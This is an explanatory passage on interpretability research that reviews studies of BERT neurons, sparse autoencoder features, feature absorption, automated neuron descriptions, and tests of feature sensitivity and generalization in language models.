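Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the datasets contain different kinds of writing, and a simple classifier could usually tell from the 768 numbers which dataset a sentence came from. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to come from one cluster, such as questions about songs, even if the direction has nothing to do with songs. Third, the annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 0.56 patterns per set on average, and another found 1.6.

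Some neurons did have a consistent link to particular words. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four, so most of the links found in all four are probably real.

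The three patterns for neuron 221 may also have names in common, since all nine example sentences in the paper name a person, a band or an organisation. The neuron might respond to names, much as the unit that Mu and Andreas labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seemed to respond to vertical rails. Nine sentences are far too few to establish this, but comparing sentences with and without names in each dataset would test it.

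### How a sparse autoencoder finds its features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues describe a small language model with a polysemantic neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons that respond to only one thing.

For each token, the sparse autoencoder receives the activations of a whole layer, x, and tries to rebuild them as a sum:

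x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, which is a fixed combination of neurons with a total length of 1. Each f is the strength of that direction for the current token, and b is a constant. The autoencoder calculates each f from x in the same way that an ordinary ReLU unit does, so none is negative. Training adjusts the directions and weights to minimise

(squared error of the rebuilt activations) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

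The second term penalizes every active direction, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them for each token. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from a layer with 512 neurons. The largest autoencoder had 131,072 directions, but the team mainly studied one with 4,096.

Researchers call these directions "features", which is confusing because the word also refers to properties of the input, such as fur or Arabic script. A sparse feature, like a unit, may respond to such properties.

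### A sparse feature for Arabic script

One of the 4,096 sparse features seemed to respond to Arabic script. To check, Bricken and colleagues needed a measure of Arabic script that did not depend on the feature. They scored each piece of text s by

log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

which is positive if s is more probable in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. This is easy to estimate because the script has its own set of characters.

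Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but these made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5. Based on the first two figures, the feature was about 3,300 times as likely to be active for a token in Arabic script as for any other token.

Monarch butterflies were about as rare in the AlexNet study, but by the same calculation, unit fc6.1199 was only about six times as likely to be active for a monarch as for another image. The comparison overstates the sparse feature's advantage, because a script is much easier to recognise than a butterfly.

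The feature's recall was weaker. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the script score, which would imply a recall of roughly 70% if both were yes-or-no measures. In the examples the researchers looked at, the feature was inactive on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different sparse feature was active.

Text in Farsi and Urdu also activated the feature. Both languages use the Arabic script but are not closely related to Arabic, so the feature probably responds to the script and not the language. Arabic written in Latin letters would test this further, because it keeps the language but changes the script. Removing the feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, which shows that the model uses the feature.

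Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked features that were easy to test. They could not have defined text about fantasy games so simply.

### Feature absorption

Gaps like the one at "al-" can result from how sparse autoencoders learn. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied sparse features for the first letters of words in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1-score of 0.81. But it was inactive for the word "short", while feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

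This happens because training penalises active features. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1 for the word "short". An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs both, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activations with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes "starts with S", and a "starts with S" feature that stays inactive for "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

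The same effect appeared in a simulation where a general property was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. After training, the feature for the general property was inactive whenever the specific property was present, so it had perfect precision but missed a fifth of the inputs with the general property.

In Gemma, setting feature 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". This effect disappeared when the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction was removed first. So the model still had the information that "short" starts with S, but the autoencoder had assigned it to a different feature, 1085.

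They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those that allowed fewer to be active at once. A newer design, Matryoshka, trains small sets of features inside larger ones so that the early features stay general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this design substantially reduces absorption but does not solve all the problems of sparse autoencoders.

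Absorption makes the clipped-dog test harder to interpret. If a sparse feature that seems to detect dogs is inactive for clipped poodles, it may detect fur instead, or a separate poodle feature may have absorbed "dog".

### Testing written descriptions

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

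For each description, they used GPT-3.5 to list words and phrases that fitted it, put these into sentences and counted how many activated the neuron. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description. On average, the neurons were active for 64% of the text that should have activated them (recall), and 50% of the text that did activate them fitted the description (precision). The paper swaps the names of these two measures.

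One neuron described as "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the false alarms may have been very weak. The Arabic feature's precision would also have looked much worse in a test of only its weakest activations.

The original scores could be high despite these errors because each was based on only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake. In their sample, the original scores were almost uncorrelated with the results of the new test (−0.1).

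Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness when they added incorrect labels to a concept, which should lower the correlation between activations and labels. The correlation fell for 99.9% of units when inputs were sampled evenly, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the top activations. They also warn that tests using only generated examples are biased towards descriptions that are too narrow. For example, generated Arabic news stories would all activate the Arabic-script feature, so "Arabic news" would seem to be a perfect description.

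Huang and colleagues next tested whether the model used the neurons as their descriptions suggested. For example, they might give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replace a neuron's activation with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer "2001". They tried this with groups of neurons that had similar descriptions, such as numbers, verbs or places.

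On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions affected the answer no more than random neurons did. Neurons chosen by their measured response to the relevant words had much larger effects. This suggests that the descriptions were a large part of the problem, since some neurons did carry the information. But the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

Vague wording also made the descriptions hard to test. One description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the descriptions included the phrase "related to".

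### Do sparse features respond reliably?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the sensitivity of sparse features without using written descriptions of them. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

They applied this test to an autoencoder with about a million features. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples, so poor texts do not explain the failures.

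Most features had high sensitivity, with averages of 0.85 to 0.87 in the widest autoencoders and 0.92 to 0.94 in ones with 65,000 features. Sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka autoencoders. But Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that no longer responded when the excerpts were shorter, which removed 79% of the features they had sampled from the widest autoencoder. The remaining features were probably simpler.

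This test measures recall only for text that closely resembles the top examples. It cannot distinguish a response to a topic from a response to the topic's typical words, because new texts about cooking, for example, will usually include both.

### Reasoning or the word "wait"?

Researchers had identified "reasoning features" by comparing activations for step-by-step solutions with activations for other text. But step-by-step solutions also use words such as "wait", "but" and "let" more often, so a feature found this way may respond to those words rather than to reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) aimed to separate the two in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

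For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues chose the 100 sparse features that best separated text with reasoning from text without it. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the largest effect, which made a positive result more likely.

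Inserting words can show that those words are enough to activate a feature, but the feature might also respond to reasoning. For the features that passed the first test, the researchers therefore used a language model to search for text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. It found both, and no feature met all the criteria for a reasoning feature. This standard is very strict, since a determined search would probably find some errors in any detector. The share of ordinary paraphrases that fail to activate a feature would be more informative.

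Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse autoencoders might favour typical words. In a simplified model where the directions are at right angles, a sparsity penalty with weight λ lowers each strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Suppose "wait" has a strength of 1 in a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning has the same total squared strength spread over 100 directions, with a strength of about 0.1 in each. If λ is 0.6, "wait" keeps a strength of 0.7, but the rest keeps less than 0.3% of its squared strength. Real autoencoders can learn other directions, so this shows only how such a bias could arise.

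*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a simpler test. A judge looks at ten strong activations of a sparse feature. The feature passes only if one concept best explains at least six of them and no rule about wording is sufficient to explain them. This removes features that obviously respond to a fixed phrase. But a feature whose ten examples all contain different cooking words could pass even if it never responds to cooking described in other words.

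### Unfamiliar text

Sparse features can also fail when the same concept appears in a new setting. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The best features, chosen using 2,000 questions about short passages, were right about 80% of the time on similar questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe using the whole layer.

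The results on other datasets varied widely. Some features still worked well on equations or on another set of passages but did badly on yes-or-no questions. The probe was also unreliable. There were good features for some of the other datasets, but they were not the ones found with the original questions. "Answerable" was therefore too broad a name for many of the original features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared single sparse features with classifiers that used all of a layer's activations. It tested both on eight datasets with changes such as a different language or altered names, and the classifiers generally performed better. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both methods can fail on new combinations of familiar properties. In its toy example, sparse autoencoders could not reconstruct an unseen combination, but a slower method succeeded by searching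 for the best few directions for each input.

False alarms may also increase when text contains errors. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typing errors to short stories and found that more sparse features became active as the errors increased. A feature's response to garbled text is therefore weak evidence of what it normally detects. The same is true of an image network unit's response to doodles.

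### Testing the recipe unit

As in image networks, a text unit's top examples can measure precision but not recall. Large text collections make this problem worse. If a collection has 100,000 sentences about cooking and a unit responds to only 1% of them, those 1,000 sentences can still fill its top 20.

To measure recall for the recipe unit, a researcher would have to collect passages about cooking without using the unit's activations. The passages should come from several sources, such as cookbooks, novels and online forums, because BERT's neurons seemed to change meaning from one source to another. The researcher could then test the unit on medicine labels and spelling lists to measure how often the pattern or the words activate it when the topic isn't cooking.

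Text is easier to edit than photographs. Replacing "tablespoon" with "spoonful" leaves every other word unchanged and creates no visual artefacts. But the activation at a token can depend on earlier tokens, so researchers should compare activations over the whole passage, not just at the replaced word.

If the recipe unit is a sparse feature, the researcher should also check which other features are active in the passages it misses. A feature for eggs might have absorbed "cooking", just as the feature for "short" absorbed "starts with S". Scoring the two features as a group would raise recall, but the group would also be active for eggs in a bird's nest, so the researcher would have to measure the group's precision again.
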